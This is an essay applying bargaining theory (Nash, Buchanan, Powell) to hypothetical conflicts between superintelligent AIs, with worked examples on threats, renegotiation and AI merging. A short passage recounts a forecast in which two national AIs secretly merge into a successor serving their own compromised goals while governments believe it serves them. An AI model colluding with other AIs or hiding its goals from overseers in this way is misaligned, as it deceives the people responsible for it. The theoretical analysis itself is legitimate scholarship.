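# Threat points and renegotiation in bargaining between superintelligent agents

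## The claim and the bargaining theory behind it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement that each is free to refuse. Its standard cases are economic, such as wage talks between an employer and a union or trade between two states. Political scientists also use it to explain why countries sometimes fight over things they could have divided. Some writers on artificial intelligence have applied it to a more speculative case, in which two superintelligent agents (AI systems far more capable than any human) have conflicting goals and can each do the other serious damage.

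These writers mostly expect the agents to settle instead of fighting, and some expect the terms to be proportional to the agents' relative power. A common argument for proportional terms is that no others would last, because a party that got too little for its power would eventually demand a renegotiation. Bargaining theory gives good support for expecting a settlement. Its support for proportional terms is weaker and depends on what the agents can enforce and what happens to them if talks fail.

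### Merging instead of fighting

The cryptographer Dai (2008) made an early proposal in *trade or merge?*, which starts with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because they lack information. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the managers of the larger firm have interests that differ from its owners'. Two AIs face the same choice, but merging seems to have fewer drawbacks for them. They can build a third AI that maximizes a weighted average of their goals, check its design once while they build it, and give it everything they own. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily combine into one, but left open what the weights would be.

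The blogger Scott Alexander suggested weighting each agent's goals by its chance of winning a war. In his story, humans make an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy make one that wants thumbtacks, and the two meet. If either AI starts a war, it might lose, and even a victory would use up resources and could leave it too weak to hold off a third party. Nobody knows how much a losing superintelligence could destroy, either. And if both can predict the result, there is little point in fighting. They could divide the universe by treaty. If they trust each other enough, they could instead make a value handshake, a deal in which they merge into one agent that pursues both sets of goals. If the paperclip AI would have won with probability 60%, the new agent makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander thought this better than a treaty because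 the merged agent can put each resource to the use that suits it best, and can face outsiders as one.

He said less about the ratio. He treated strength and the chance of military victory as roughly the same, and gave no argument that the weights must follow either. Later in the essay he even allowed that strong agents might give weak ones extra weight, as a hedge against situations where the strong agents are themselves the weak party.

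*AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story, includes a similar merger on Earth. An American and a Chinese superintelligence propose that both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It carries over the goals of the two AIs, which compromised to avoid fighting each other, although the governments believe it will serve both nations.

*freeing thucydides* gives a more general reason to expect settlements. Following the political scientist James Fearon, it argues that there is almost always some agreement both sides prefer to war. Even a country nearly certain to win would do better with a settlement that reflects its advantage and spares it the damage of fighting. On this account, states fight anyway because they hide information from each other and cannot bind themselves to keep the terms. The essay proposes that AI systems could enforce those terms. It makes an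 exception for agents that value each other's losses for their own sake, since the destruction of war is then no longer a loss for both sides.

### The argument from renegotiation

All this is a reason to settle, but it doesn't determine the terms. The case for particular terms starts with what the parties can do after they sign. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise come out on top. Once one of them becomes confident that it could take most of the resources by breaking the deal, it has a strong selfish reason to do so, and the usual deterrents of lost reputation and sanctions stop mattering to it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*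 (2026) formally models a similar worry about humans and an AI whose power grows between two periods. Unless the parties can commit in advance, they negotiate a new agreement in the second period, with new values for the AI's capability, its independence from humans, its bargaining power and the cost of conflict.

Both works concern a change in power after the deal, but a broader form of the argument applies even when the balance of power stays the same. Suppose the paperclip AI, which has a 60% chance of winning a war, has agreed to take only half of the universe. Its share is smaller than its chance of winning, so it demands more. The thumbtack AI knows that it would probably lose a war, so it concedes. The demands continue until the split reaches 60-40, when each agent's share matches its strength. Since both agents can foresee this, they move to 60-40 immediately.

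It is not obvious that the paperclip AI would fight over the difference, that the thumbtack AI should believe it would, or that the demands should stop at 60. Terms can also depend on power without any expectation of renegotiation. In *freeing thucydides*, the distribution of hard power at the time of the talks decides the outcome, and the AI enforcer then holds that outcome in place permanently, whatever the parties might have been able to demand later.

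### Payoffs and the disagreement point

To check these steps one needs a few definitions. Most of them go back to the mathematician Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*.

Utility is a number that represents how much a party wants an outcome. The scale also covers gambles, so a fair coin toss between two outcomes has a utility halfway between theirs. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as with temperature, so comparing two parties' utilities does not show which of them wants something more. A party's payoff is the utility it gets. The feasible set contains every pair of payoffs that the parties could reach by some agreement, including an agreement to let chance decide. Such lotteries matter for agents with all-or-nothing goals, which cannot split a prize but can draw lots for it. The Pareto frontier consists of the outcomes from which no party can gain unless another loses.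 If two parties are dividing 100 units and each wants as many as it can get, every division that uses all 100 is on the frontier, including both 50-50 and 100-0.

The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs the parties receive while they have no agreement. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any one party can bring about disagreement alone, whereas an agreement needs everyone's consent. In the survey's main example, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate over a tariff, and disagreement means the old tariff stays and the country does not join. For rival superintelligences, war is the natural candidate for the disagreement outcome, although failed talks can also end in other ways, and the agents may be able to choose their threats beforehand.

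Strictly speaking, Nash's 1950 article does not cover war, because he assumed that neither party could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fits two people who might swap goods, but not two armies. One can still apply his solution by treating the expected result of the war as a fixed disagreement point.

### The Nash solution

The Nash bargaining solution is the division that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. If an agreement gives payoffs x and y, and the parties would get d and e without one, the solution is the feasible pair, with neither party below its disagreement payoff, that makes

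(x − d) × (y − e)

as large as possible. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack each own a few small things and have no money. Bill hands over a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units on his scale and Jack gains 5 on his, which makes a product of 60. If Bill threw in his box as well, the gains would be 8 and 6 and the product only 48.

Nash proved that the product rule is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms. First, the parties do not settle on an agreement if another would make both better off. Second, if the problem looks the same from both sides, they get the same payoff. Third, changing the scale that measures a party's utility does not change the agreement. Fourth, if the parties would choose some agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options are removed.

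The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs, which is allowed because the scales are arbitrary, so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the agreement with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible agreement has payoffs that add up to more than 2, since some lottery between it and (1, 1) would then give a larger product. The feasible set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose edge is the line where payoffs add up to 2. In that larger set, (1, 1) is the only choice that is symmetric and wastes nothing. Removing the extra options does not change the choice, so (1, 1) also solves the original problem.

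Theorists disagree, as Kıbrıs notes, about whether the options that drop out in the last axiom are really irrelevant to the choice. For questions of power, symmetry matters more. Nash explained it as equal bargaining skill. Without it, the other axioms allow a family of weighted rules, which maximize

(x − d)^w × (y − e)^(1 − w)

where w, a number between 0 and 1, is the first party's bargaining power. So "power" can enter a bargaining problem in two places: through what a party would get without a deal, and through the weight w. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* keeps them apart in just this way. In its model the cost of conflict lowers what humans get if talks fail, while the AI's bargaining power shifts the split itself. Attitudes to risk count as well. In the tariff example of Kıbrıs, the agreed rate falls from 1/2 to 1/3 when the candidate country, which wants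 a high tariff, becomes more cautious about gambles, although disagreement is worth the same to it as before.

None of this theory models time. The Nash solution estimates what two rational parties should expect from a chance to bargain. It includes no earlier or later treaties, so it cannot by itself show that a division will last. It may not even predict the first agreement between AIs. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, that can make credible commitments before they talk. If Alice has committed to demanding 50% and Bob to demanding 70%, they reach no agreement, and each does whatever it had committed to do if bargaining failed. The model does not assume that such agents will reach Nash's division or any other standard solution.

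### A war with odds of 60 to 40

Suppose the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) in Alexander's story dispute 100 units of resources. A would win a war with probability 0.6. War would destroy 20% of the resources, and the winner would take the rest. Payoffs are linear in resources, so war is worth as much to A as 0.6 × 80 = 48 units for certain, and as much to B as 0.4 × 80 = 32.

The power-determined bargaining set consists of all feasible divisions that give each party at least what it expects from open conflict. If A and B waste nothing, A receives between 48 and 68 units in this set. The 20-unit range equals the amount that war would have destroyed. The Nash solution splits those 20 units equally, so A receives 58 units and B receives 42.

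| Division (A-B) | A's gain over war | B's gain over war | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45-55 | −3 | 23 | outside the set |
| 50-50 | 2 | 18 | 36 |
| 58-42 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 60-40 | 12 | 8 | 96 |
| 70-30 | 22 | −2 | outside the set |

Alexander's 60-40 split is in the set, but it is not the Nash solution. It requires a weighted rule with w = 0.6, which gives A 60% of the 20 units saved, or 12, on top of its 48. Whatever the odds and the damage, a party that expects a certain fraction of what war would leave, and gets the same fraction of what peace saves, ends up with that fraction of the whole. A proportional division thus uses A's military odds twice, once for what A would get from war and once for its share of what peace saves. There may be a good reason for that, but it needs to be given, because an agent that is better at fighting is not necessarily better at bargaining.

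An equal split is also in the set, giving A two units more than war would and B eighteen more. With this much destruction, the equal split stays in the set as long as A's chance of victory is no higher than 62.5%.

Risk aversion greatly widens the range of deals both sides would accept. Forethought imagines two powers that would each end up with 10,000 units if they came to dominate and 1 unit if they did not, and that care about the order of magnitude of what they hold. At even odds, each values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, so both would prefer an equal split of 5,000 each. Both would still accept that split at any odds between about 8% and 92%. A power with a 60% chance of winning would settle for anything above roughly 250 units. A paperclip maximizer with linear payoffs is not risk-averse, so its room for agreement comes entirely from the damage that war would do.

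### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that terms must follow power can mean at least three things, and the war example shows how they differ. The weakest is that no party stays below its conflict payoff. This rules out 45-55, where A would do better by fighting, and 70-30, where B would. It allows any split in between that the set allows, including the equal split.

The drift claim is that terms shift in favour of the more powerful party. If it is right, an equal split between A and B should gradually shift towards A, even though both prefer the equal split to war. The drift claim does not include an end point for this shift. The single-division claim is that the parties will eventually abandon every division except one, which might be 58-42, 60-40 or some other split.

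Evidence for the minimum claim is not evidence for the stronger ones. Someone who shows that A would walk away from 45-55 has shown nothing about 50-50. The story in which the paperclip AI keeps asking for more requires at least the drift claim. For the story to end at exactly 60-40, the single-division claim must also be true.

### Consent, threats and enforcement

"Renegotiation" also refers to two different events in the argument. Renegotiation by consent is a change of terms that every party prefers to the existing ones. Suppose A and B had signed a treaty that gives them 50 and 40 units and wastes 10 on border patrols. Both would prefer 55-45. But once they waste nothing, no further change would benefit both. In a move from 50-50 to 58-42, B would lose eight units, so B has no reason to agree to it on its merits.

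Revision under threat is a change of terms that one party accepts only because refusing would leave it worse off. B would rather have 42 units than the 32 it expects from war, so if A really will fight unless it gets 58, B should give in. The credibility of A's threat depends on the current division. At 45-55, A gains three units by fighting, so B should take the threat seriously. At 50-50, A loses two units by fighting, so B can refuse and expect A to back down, unless A can bind itself to a war it does not want. Self-interest is therefore enough for the minimum claim, at least while war remains possible and the losses from it are no greater than before the deal. The drift and single-division claims require something more, such as a binding threat or a later change in the odds.

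Much depends on how the agents enforce each other's commitments and their own. Under outside enforcement, a third party such as a court punishes whoever breaks the terms. In a self-enforcing agreement, each party keeps the terms out of self-interest, for instance because the other would retaliate. With technical commitment, the agents change their own design, or hand control to a system both have inspected, so that they no longer could or would break the terms. The parties to a value handshake, an extreme form of technical commitment, bargain over weights in a joint goal, and a weight of 60% need not produce 60% of the resources. Two superintelligences with nothing more powerful than themselves to act as a court would have to rely on self-interest or technical commitment. But an agent that can bind itself to a treaty can presumably also bind itself to carry out a threat.

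## The view that agreements drift towards the balance of power

The economist James Buchanan argued that agreements drift towards the balance of power in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), where he examined why self-interested people would accept a legal order and keep accepting it. He was writing about citizens, but he started from a situation much like that of two superintelligences with no court above them. The political scientist Robert Powell later used game theory to work out when a state would gain by overturning the existing division of territory. Both concluded that terms far out of line with power are fragile, and Powell's model is exact enough to show how far out of line they have to be.

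### A distribution without laws

Buchanan set out his theory in the chapter *Constitutional Contract*, which begins with two people who share an island and have no laws. Each can spend effort on producing food, stealing the other's stocks or guarding his own. They adjust to each other until neither can do better by changing his own mix. Following Winston Bush, Buchanan called the result the natural distribution. It need not be equal, since people differ in how well they produce, steal and defend. Nobody has agreed to it or owns anything by right. In bargaining terms it is a disagreement point, and it is fairly predictable, so each person knows roughly what he would have without a deal.

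Stealing and guarding produce nothing, so both people would gain from an agreement to disarm. Many agreements would leave both better off than anarchy. Buchanan thought people might agree to let each person keep what he produces, because that rule is simple. However, someone who lives better by stealing than he could by working would refuse unless the other person also gave him some goods at the start. The economist Pierre Lemieux wrote in a 2018 Econlib essay on the book that people who are better at predation than at production might have to be bought off. This applies the minimum claim to a first contract, since nobody would sign for less than he would get under anarchy.

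### Renegotiation expectations

Buchanan argues for drift in the next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*. He held that a natural distribution still exists underneath any legal order, as the state of affairs that would return if the order collapsed. This distribution changes as people grow stronger or weaker. People therefore compare their legal rights with what they could expect if everyone renegotiated the contract. Buchanan called this their "renegotiation expectations" and treated it as a range of acceptable positions, not a single figure. People whose rights fall within the range are more likely to obey the rules willingly.

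He expected obedience to weaken over time. The founders of a legal order gave their word, but their sons did not, and some sons find that the rules give them less than they could now negotiate. In his illustration, the share of behaviour that breaks the rules rises from 0.001% to 0.01% with no change in enforcement. The community can then pay for more enforcement or revise the contract to bring it back towards what people expect.

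His main example has two people, also called A and B, who start with unequal strength and later become equals:

| Situation | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Anarchy at first | 10 | 2 |
| First contract | 15 | 7 |
| Anarchy as A later imagines it | 6 | 6 |
| Revised contract | 13 | 9 |

The first contract gives A and B each five units more than anarchy. Years later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now leave them with about six units each. The contract still entitles A to 15 units, but he thinks B has become much more likely to violate it. Buchanan argued that A might willingly accept a split of 13 units for himself and nine for B, giving up two units to make the other 13 safer.

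If rights were simply shares of a fixed stock, A would never agree, because B could gain only what A lost. Buchanan answered that A compares a fairly safe 13 with a 15 that he expects to lose in part. The change is then renegotiation by consent, although A consents only because he fears what B might otherwise do. Buchanan suspected that some wealthy people who call for redistribution in the name of justice are making the same calculation, perhaps without realising it. He thought this most likely among people who own a lot of property, particularly inherited property, since their wealth may have little to do with how they would fare in a struggle.

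These numbers illustrate drift, but they don't determine a single division. If payoffs are linear in units, the first contract is the Nash solution, since both parties gain five. After the change in strength, the Nash solution and a split in proportion to power would both be 11:11. Buchanan stopped halfway, at 13:9, and gave no reason for that figure. His first contract was not proportional to power either, because A had five-sixths of the goods in anarchy and about two-thirds under the contract. It is also unclear how B could force a change, since the seven units he already has are more than the six he would get in anarchy.

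### Enforcement and the motive to defect

Two parties enforce their contract by threatening to return to anarchy. In a large community, each person can break the rules without expecting everyone else to follow, so the members appoint a state to punish violations. Buchanan therefore used a three-person example in which anarchy gives 10:2:2 and the contract gives 15:7:7. Later, A, who receives 15 under the contract, thinks anarchy would give everyone six. He has no reason to concede anything as long as he trusts the state to uphold 15:7:7. He concedes only if he expects the state to become reluctant to enforce those terms, which Buchanan thought might happen as legal rights moved further from the natural distribution.

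Buchanan also made two concessions that weaken the link between power and stability. The first was that people have a motive to defect under any terms. In one of his two-person examples, A gains three units by breaking the contract if B keeps it, and B gains four by breaking it if A keeps it, although fear of retaliation should restrain them both. Even someone whose terms are better than he could get by renegotiating would gain by cheating if he could escape punishment. The second concession was that there is no purely economic reason for people with poor terms to defect sooner than others. Buchanan thought poor terms mattered because they weaken people's moral commitment to the rules, which makes the rules harder to enforce.

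Buchanan conceded that a determined enough government could maintain "almost any set of rights", so more enforcement can replace renegotiation. He doubted that a democratic government could do this for long against the expectations of large numbers of its citizens.

Both concessions matter more for AIs than for citizens. Buchanan expected drift because heirs stop feeling bound by their fathers' promises and officials lose the will to punish. An enforcement system that two superintelligences had designed and inspected together might have neither weakness. Buchanan later wrote, in a 2004 passage quoted in Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013), that he and his colleagues had perhaps been too quick to presume that their assumptions about behaviour in anarchy had an empirical basis.

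### Adding force to a bargaining game

Powell's argument does not depend on assumptions about conscience or political will. In *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, Powell (1996) started from a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie and both prefer to get their share sooner. He made the players two states that already hold shares of a territory, and added the option of war. A state that receives an offer can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. The game ends when one state accepts or attacks.

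Let q be the first state's present share and 1 − q the second's. If they fight, the first state wins everything with probability p, and the second with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs them c1 and c2, on a scale where the whole territory is worth 1. A state is dissatisfied if it prefers war to the present division. For the first state this means

p − c1 > U1(q)

where U1(q) is the utility of its present share. The second state is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c2 > U2(1 − q). When the states are risk-neutral, so that the utility of a share is simply its size, neither is dissatisfied as long as

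p − c1 ≤ q ≤ p + c2

This band of divisions is c1 + c2 wide, so it is wider when war costs more. Risk aversion widens it further. At most one state can be dissatisfied at a time, because both would prefer war only if their expected shares of the territory, minus the costs of fighting, added up to more than the whole.

The paperclip and thumbtack AIs fit this model. War would destroy 20 units. The paperclip AI's expected share of that loss is 12 units and the thumbtack AI's is 8, so c1 is 0.12 and c2 is 0.08. The band is then the same as the power-determined bargaining set, which runs from 48 to 68 units for the paperclip AI.

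If each side knows the other's costs, there is no war. Inside the band, neither side can credibly threaten to fight, so the division stays as it is. A paperclip AI that held 50 units would get nothing more. Outside the band, the satisfied side offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and fighting. If the paperclip AI held 45 units, it would get three more, bringing it to 48, short of the 58 units of the Nash solution and the 60 that would match its odds of victory.

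Powell treated a wider class of disputes in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996), including lawsuits and quarrels within coalition governments. The power to impose a settlement is an outside option, which is what a party gets by ending the bargaining for good. The parties may also have joint gains left to collect, for instance because their present arrangement wastes something. A party is then dissatisfied if it would get more by imposing a settlement than by bargaining without that power. When patient players bargain without the power to impose a settlement, the result is close to the Nash solution. If no joint gains remain, the result is the existing division, as in the model of war.

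### Why the risk of war grows with the gap

War becomes possible once the states are unsure of each other's costs. Suppose the second state is satisfied but thinks the first may not be. It would like to concede just enough to prevent an attack, but it doesn't know how much that is. A larger offer makes an attack less likely, but it wastes territory if the first state would have accepted less. The second state often does best to offer less than would guarantee peace and accept some risk of war.

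Further bargaining doesn't remove the risk. The second state will never offer more than it would take to satisfy the toughest opponent it might be facing, the one with the lowest cost of fighting. If some dissatisfied types of the first state rejected an offer and asked for more, the toughest of them could expect later offers to be worth no more to it than war. Since it would have to wait for those offers, it would do better to attack at once. The same reasoning applies to the toughest type in any group that might make a counteroffer, so no dissatisfied type makes one. The second state's proposal is therefore in effect a final offer, which a dissatisfied opponent either accepts or answers with an attack.

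Powell calculated the risk for risk-neutral states that each think the other's cost could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Suppose p is greater than q, so that the first state may be dissatisfied. If the second state offers x, the first attacks when its cost is below p − x, which happens with probability p − x. A second state with cost c2 does best to offer p − (1 − c2)/2, unless this is less than the first state already has, in which case it concedes nothing. Averaging over all the possible values of c2 gives the probability of war:

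|p − q| − |p − q|²

The formula holds until the gap between p and q reaches 1/2, after which the probability of war stays at 1/4. A gap of 0.1 gives a 9% chance of war, and a gap of 0.3 gives 21%. As the gap widens, more of the first state's possible types would rather fight than keep what they have, and the second state's concessions only partly offset this.

In this example, the risk of war is zero only when q equals p. If the paperclip AI had a 60% chance of winning, only a 60-40 division would carry no risk. This is the best support for proportional terms in Powell's work, but it depends on the assumption that fighting might cost nothing. If each state knows that fighting would cost the other at least some minimum amount, the risk is zero whenever the gap between q and p is smaller than both minimums.

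Suppose the two AIs know only that war would cost each of them at least five units. Any division that gives the paperclip AI between 55 and 65 units is safe. An equal split is risky because the thumbtack AI can't rule out that its rival would fight over it. The thumbtack AI might offer a few more units as a precaution, and the paperclip AI would accept them even if its true cost was 12 and it would never have attacked. Uncertainty can therefore move terms towards the stronger party even when that party is bluffing. There would be less room for this if the agents could inspect each other's designs.

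Powell showed that the risk of war is lowest when benefits match power, whatever the states believe about each other's costs, as long as neither is risk-seeking. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, he proved that a wider gap between benefits and power never lowers the risk if the states are risk-neutral or their positions are sufficiently symmetric. He also found a case where it does, with risk-averse states bargaining from very different positions.

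The result also depends on how a crisis unfolds. In a model by Fearon, one state seizes something and the other must either accept the loss or go to war, and the risk of war does not depend on the distribution of power. In Powell's model, states can exchange offers before either uses force, which may better describe two AIs that would both rather settle.

Historical evidence has not settled the matter. Some scholars have argued that peace is safest when power is equal, and others that it is safest when one state is much stronger. Some statistical studies had supported each view, and others had found no relation. Powell suggested that the results conflicted because researchers had ignored how benefits were divided beforehand. In his model, an equal balance of power should be safe if the existing division is also equal, and dangerous if one side holds nearly everything. The model could explain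 the conflicting results, but they do not confirm it, and Powell acknowledged that he had no way to measure how much states valued the existing division.

### How far the terms would move

Powell's models support the minimum claim that a party either gets a concession or fights if it would do better by fighting. They also support a limited drift, which starts when a change in power leaves a party with less than its conflict payoff. Suppose the two AIs have agreed on 58-42, and the paperclip AI's chance of victory then rises from 60% to 80%. War is now worth 64 units to it, so the thumbtack AI concedes six units and the split becomes 64-36. The drift stops there, although the balance of power is now 80-20.

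If the odds then return to 60%, the split stays at 64-36, because 64 is within the original band of 48 to 68. The split changes only when a party would get more from conflict than from its current share, and then only by enough to make up the difference. Two pairs of agents with the same balance of power could therefore have quite different agreements, depending on how power had shifted in the past.

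This example goes beyond Powell's 1996 models, in which p is fixed and the first accepted offer ends the game. The models show whether an existing division would survive one round of bargaining under threat of war, but not what happens when the parties expect power to change. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts can lead to war. The 1996 models also assume that an agreement doesn't make either side stronger, but an AI that received more resources could use them to build weapons and then demand still more.

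As long as an agreement stays inside the band and both sides know how much they would lose by fighting, nothing in the models forces a change. An agreement can also survive some uncertainty about power itself. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models a government and a rebel group whose relative armaments are subject to a random shock. If the possible shocks are small enough, the right division of resources can keep the peace on its own. Peace can withstand larger shocks when one side is much better armed, because the weaker side would probably lose even with the best luck. When war destroys less, peace can withstand only smaller shocks. Two AIs that would destroy little by fighting would therefore have to keep their terms close to the balance of power. If fighting would ruin most of what they were fighting over, they could leave an unequal bargain in place for a long time.

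## The view that threats single out one division

In Powell's models, a party can threaten only what it would actually do if the other side refused. Nash had earlier analyzed parties that can bind themselves to carry out a threat, even one they would regret carrying out. In his theory, two such parties can expect exactly one division, which makes it the best available support for the claim that threats single out one division. That division is usually not proportional to power, however, and later work has shown that the outcome depends heavily on the parties' ability to bind themselves or to bluff.

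### Nash's two-stage game

Nash's 1950 bargaining solution took the disagreement point as given, but *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) let the parties choose it in a two-stage game. Each party first commits independently to an action, or a lottery over actions, that it will take if talks fail. The expected payoffs from these commitments form the threat point. The parties then bargain and reach the Nash bargaining solution measured from that point.

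Each party therefore picks its threat to get a better deal. Since the deal always lies on the Pareto frontier, any change of threats that improves it for one party makes it worse for the other. Choosing threats is thus a purely competitive game, even though both parties want to settle. Nash proved that this game has an equilibrium, a pair of threats such that neither party can get a better deal by changing only its own threat. There may be several such pairs, but they all lead to the same final payoffs.

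Nash derived his solution both from a set of axioms and from a model of the negotiation, and Nash (1950) had outlined both approaches in a RAND paper with the same title. In the model, both parties state a demand at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each party gets what it asked for, and otherwise they carry out their threats. These rules alone leave many possible divisions, because if B is going to demand 45 units out of 100, A can do no better than demand 55, and the same is true of most other splits. Nash therefore assumed that the parties are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As this uncertainty approaches zero, only his solution remains.

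The war between the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B) illustrates the difference from Powell. In Powell's model, an equal split is stable because it gives A 50 units, and A expects only 48 from war. If A can bind itself to attack unless B signs a new treaty, the threat point is (48, 32), and A gets 58 units under the Nash solution, even though attacking would leave it worse off than the equal split.

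### The formula for transferable payoffs

The theory becomes simpler when payoffs are transferable. This means that the parties can pass some common good between them, such as money or resources, and that each values it in proportion to the amount. Let M be the most they can produce together, and let the threat point be (d, e). The Nash solution splits the gain from agreement equally, so A gets

d + (M − d − e)/2 = M/2 + (d − e)/2

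Only the difference between d and e affects A's payoff. A wants threats that make this difference as large as possible, and B wants it as small as possible. They are in effect playing a zero-sum game over the difference in their payoffs. Every finite zero-sum game has a value v, the amount that A can guarantee itself on average and that B can prevent A from exceeding. The final payoffs are therefore

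A: M/2 + v/2

B: M/2 − v/2

Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games*, called this pair the coco value, short for cooperative-competitive. Each party gets half of the best joint result, and then the one in the weaker strategic position compensates the other. Game theorists have proposed several rules for choosing an agreement, and these rules often conflict. But the main ones all give the coco value when payoffs are transferable, as Kalai and Kalai (2011) pointed out in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*.

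In one of their examples, two hot-dog vendors can each work at a beach with 200 customers or an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Their combined earnings are highest, at $680, when the first works at the beach and the second at the airport. If both threaten to go to the beach, the threat point is $300 for the first and $100 for the second. Each vendor is assigned half of the $680, and then half of the $200 difference between their threat payoffs is shifted from the second to the first. The first therefore ends up with $440 and the second with $240. To reach this division, the first earns $600 at the beach and pays $160 to the second, who earns $80 at the airport.

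Neither vendor is bluffing, since the beach is more profitable for each of them whatever the other does. A threat can also be a refusal to help. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $101. The coco value is $50 each, which they reach if the second player pays the first $51.

The formula works only if the parties can make binding agreements and pay each other, and are risk-neutral. AIs whose payoffs are linear in resources could meet these conditions. The formula would not fit the two risk-averse powers in Forethought's example, although Nash's more general theory could still apply to them.

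### Threats that neither side wants to carry out

The theory is more controversial when the best threats are ones nobody would want to carry out. Suppose two agents can produce 100 units by cooperating. Without a deal, each can hold back or strike the other. For each pair of actions, the table shows what the agents get if talks fail and the deal they would make if those actions were their threats.

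| Threats | A without a deal | B without a deal | Difference | Deal (A-B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 30 | 30 | 0 | 50-50 |
| Only A strikes | 20 | 0 | 20 | 60-40 |
| Only B strikes | 10 | 25 | −15 | 42.5-57.5 |
| Both strike | 5 | −5 | 10 | 55-45 |

If B threatens to hold, A gets 60 by threatening to strike and 50 by threatening to hold. If B threatens to strike, A gets 55 by threatening to strike and 42.5 by threatening to hold. A therefore threatens to strike either way. B does too, because threatening to strike raises its payoff from 50 to 57.5 if A threatens to hold and from 40 to 45 if A threatens to strike. With both threatening to strike, the threat point is (5, −5) and the division is 55-45.

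But if talks really failed, neither agent would want to strike. If B held, A would get 30 by holding and 20 by striking. If B struck, A would get 10 by holding and 5 by striking. B would do five units better by holding, whatever A did. If neither can bind itself, each should expect the other to hold. The disagreement point is then (30, 30), and they divide the 100 units equally.

A's extra five units therefore depend entirely on binding threats. The division also depends on which agent can make them. If only A can bind itself, B will hold when talks fail, so A threatens to strike and gets 60 units. If only B can bind itself, B gets 57.5 units. An agent's power in this example therefore includes its ability to commit as well as to do damage.

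Binding threats can even leave a party worse off than if nobody had bargained. Suppose holding gave each agent 48 units instead of 30 and the other payoffs stayed the same. The best threats are still to strike, and the deal is still 55-45, so B gets 45 units when it would have had 48 if both agents had held. Kalai and Kalai noted in 2010 that a player's coco value can be lower than what it would get in equilibrium without cooperation. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, showed that the Nash solution measured from the threat point can have the same defect. B accepts such a deal because A has already bound itself to do something worse if B refuses. B might still refuse if it had a policy of never rewarding threats.

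Nash assumed that the parties commit to their threats. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, let them choose whether to commit and considered three versions of the game. With two parties, all three versions gave essentially the same result as Nash's. With three parties, two of the versions had equilibria in which at least one party chose not to commit. The two-party prediction may therefore not hold for several superintelligences.

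It is also odd that Nash's parties can bind themselves to threats but not to demands. If they could do both, they might end up like Alice and Bob in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, whose incompatible demands rule out any agreement.

### The value of a weapon

A commenter on the forum post *Self-modification as a game theory problem* argued that merging AIs would take into account the losses a war could cause when they bargained. If a paperclip AI had "a button that can nuke half of our utility", the merged AI would give paperclips more weight.

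In Nash's theory, a button that threatens harm gains its owner a larger share if pressing it would hurt the rival more than the owner. Suppose that two agents can produce 100 units together and would otherwise have 30 each. If A has a button that cuts B's payoff to 15 and leaves A's at 30, A gets 57.5 units instead of 50. If pressing the button would also cut A's payoff to 15, A gains nothing from having it. Kohlberg and Neyman developed a similar measure for any number of players in *Cooperative Strategic Games*. It accounts for both the harm a player can do to others and the harm that such "spoilers" do to themselves. The published version, *Cooperative strategic games* (2021), notes that the measure matches the coco value when there are two players.

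One axiom behind the coco value is that an extra option never lowers a player's payoff. In ordinary games without agreements, an extra option can hurt its owner, because others change their behaviour in anticipation of it. Under the coco value, an agent would therefore have no reason to give up a weapon without getting something in return, and might have good reason to build one before talks began.

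The destructiveness of war also affects the terms. If A would win with probability 0.6 and war would destroy a fraction L of the 100 units, the threat point is 60 × (1 − L) for A and 40 × (1 − L) for B. A's share of the deal is then

50 + 10 × (1 − L)

A gets 58 units when war destroys 20% of the resources and 55 when it destroys half. As war becomes more destructive, the division becomes more equal, because there is less left for the likely winner to take. B would therefore benefit from being able to ruin the resources that A hoped to capture. A gets the 60 units that Alexander suggested only if war destroys nothing, and in that case neither agent gains anything by avoiding it.

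### Reputation in place of binding threats

Even if nothing binds A to strike, it might strike to convince B that it will never back down. Dilip Abreu and David Pearce (2007) used this idea in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* to recover Nash's division in a long-running relationship. In their model, two players play the same game repeatedly. In each period they choose an action, collect the payoffs and state a demand. Either can accept the other's current demand at any time, and a binding contract then fixes both payoffs from that moment on. The players are equally patient, so both discount future payoffs at the same rate r.

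When both players are known to be rational, this model predicts very little. Abreu and Pearce proved that the players could settle on any efficient division that gives each more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. They then added a small chance that each player is an inflexible type, which follows a fixed strategy even when another would serve it better. In the simplest version, the type makes the same demand and takes the same action in every period until the other player agrees. At least one type on each side demands the share that Nash's theory gives it and carries out Nash's threat until then. In the strike example, this type of A strikes in every period and accepts nothing below 55.

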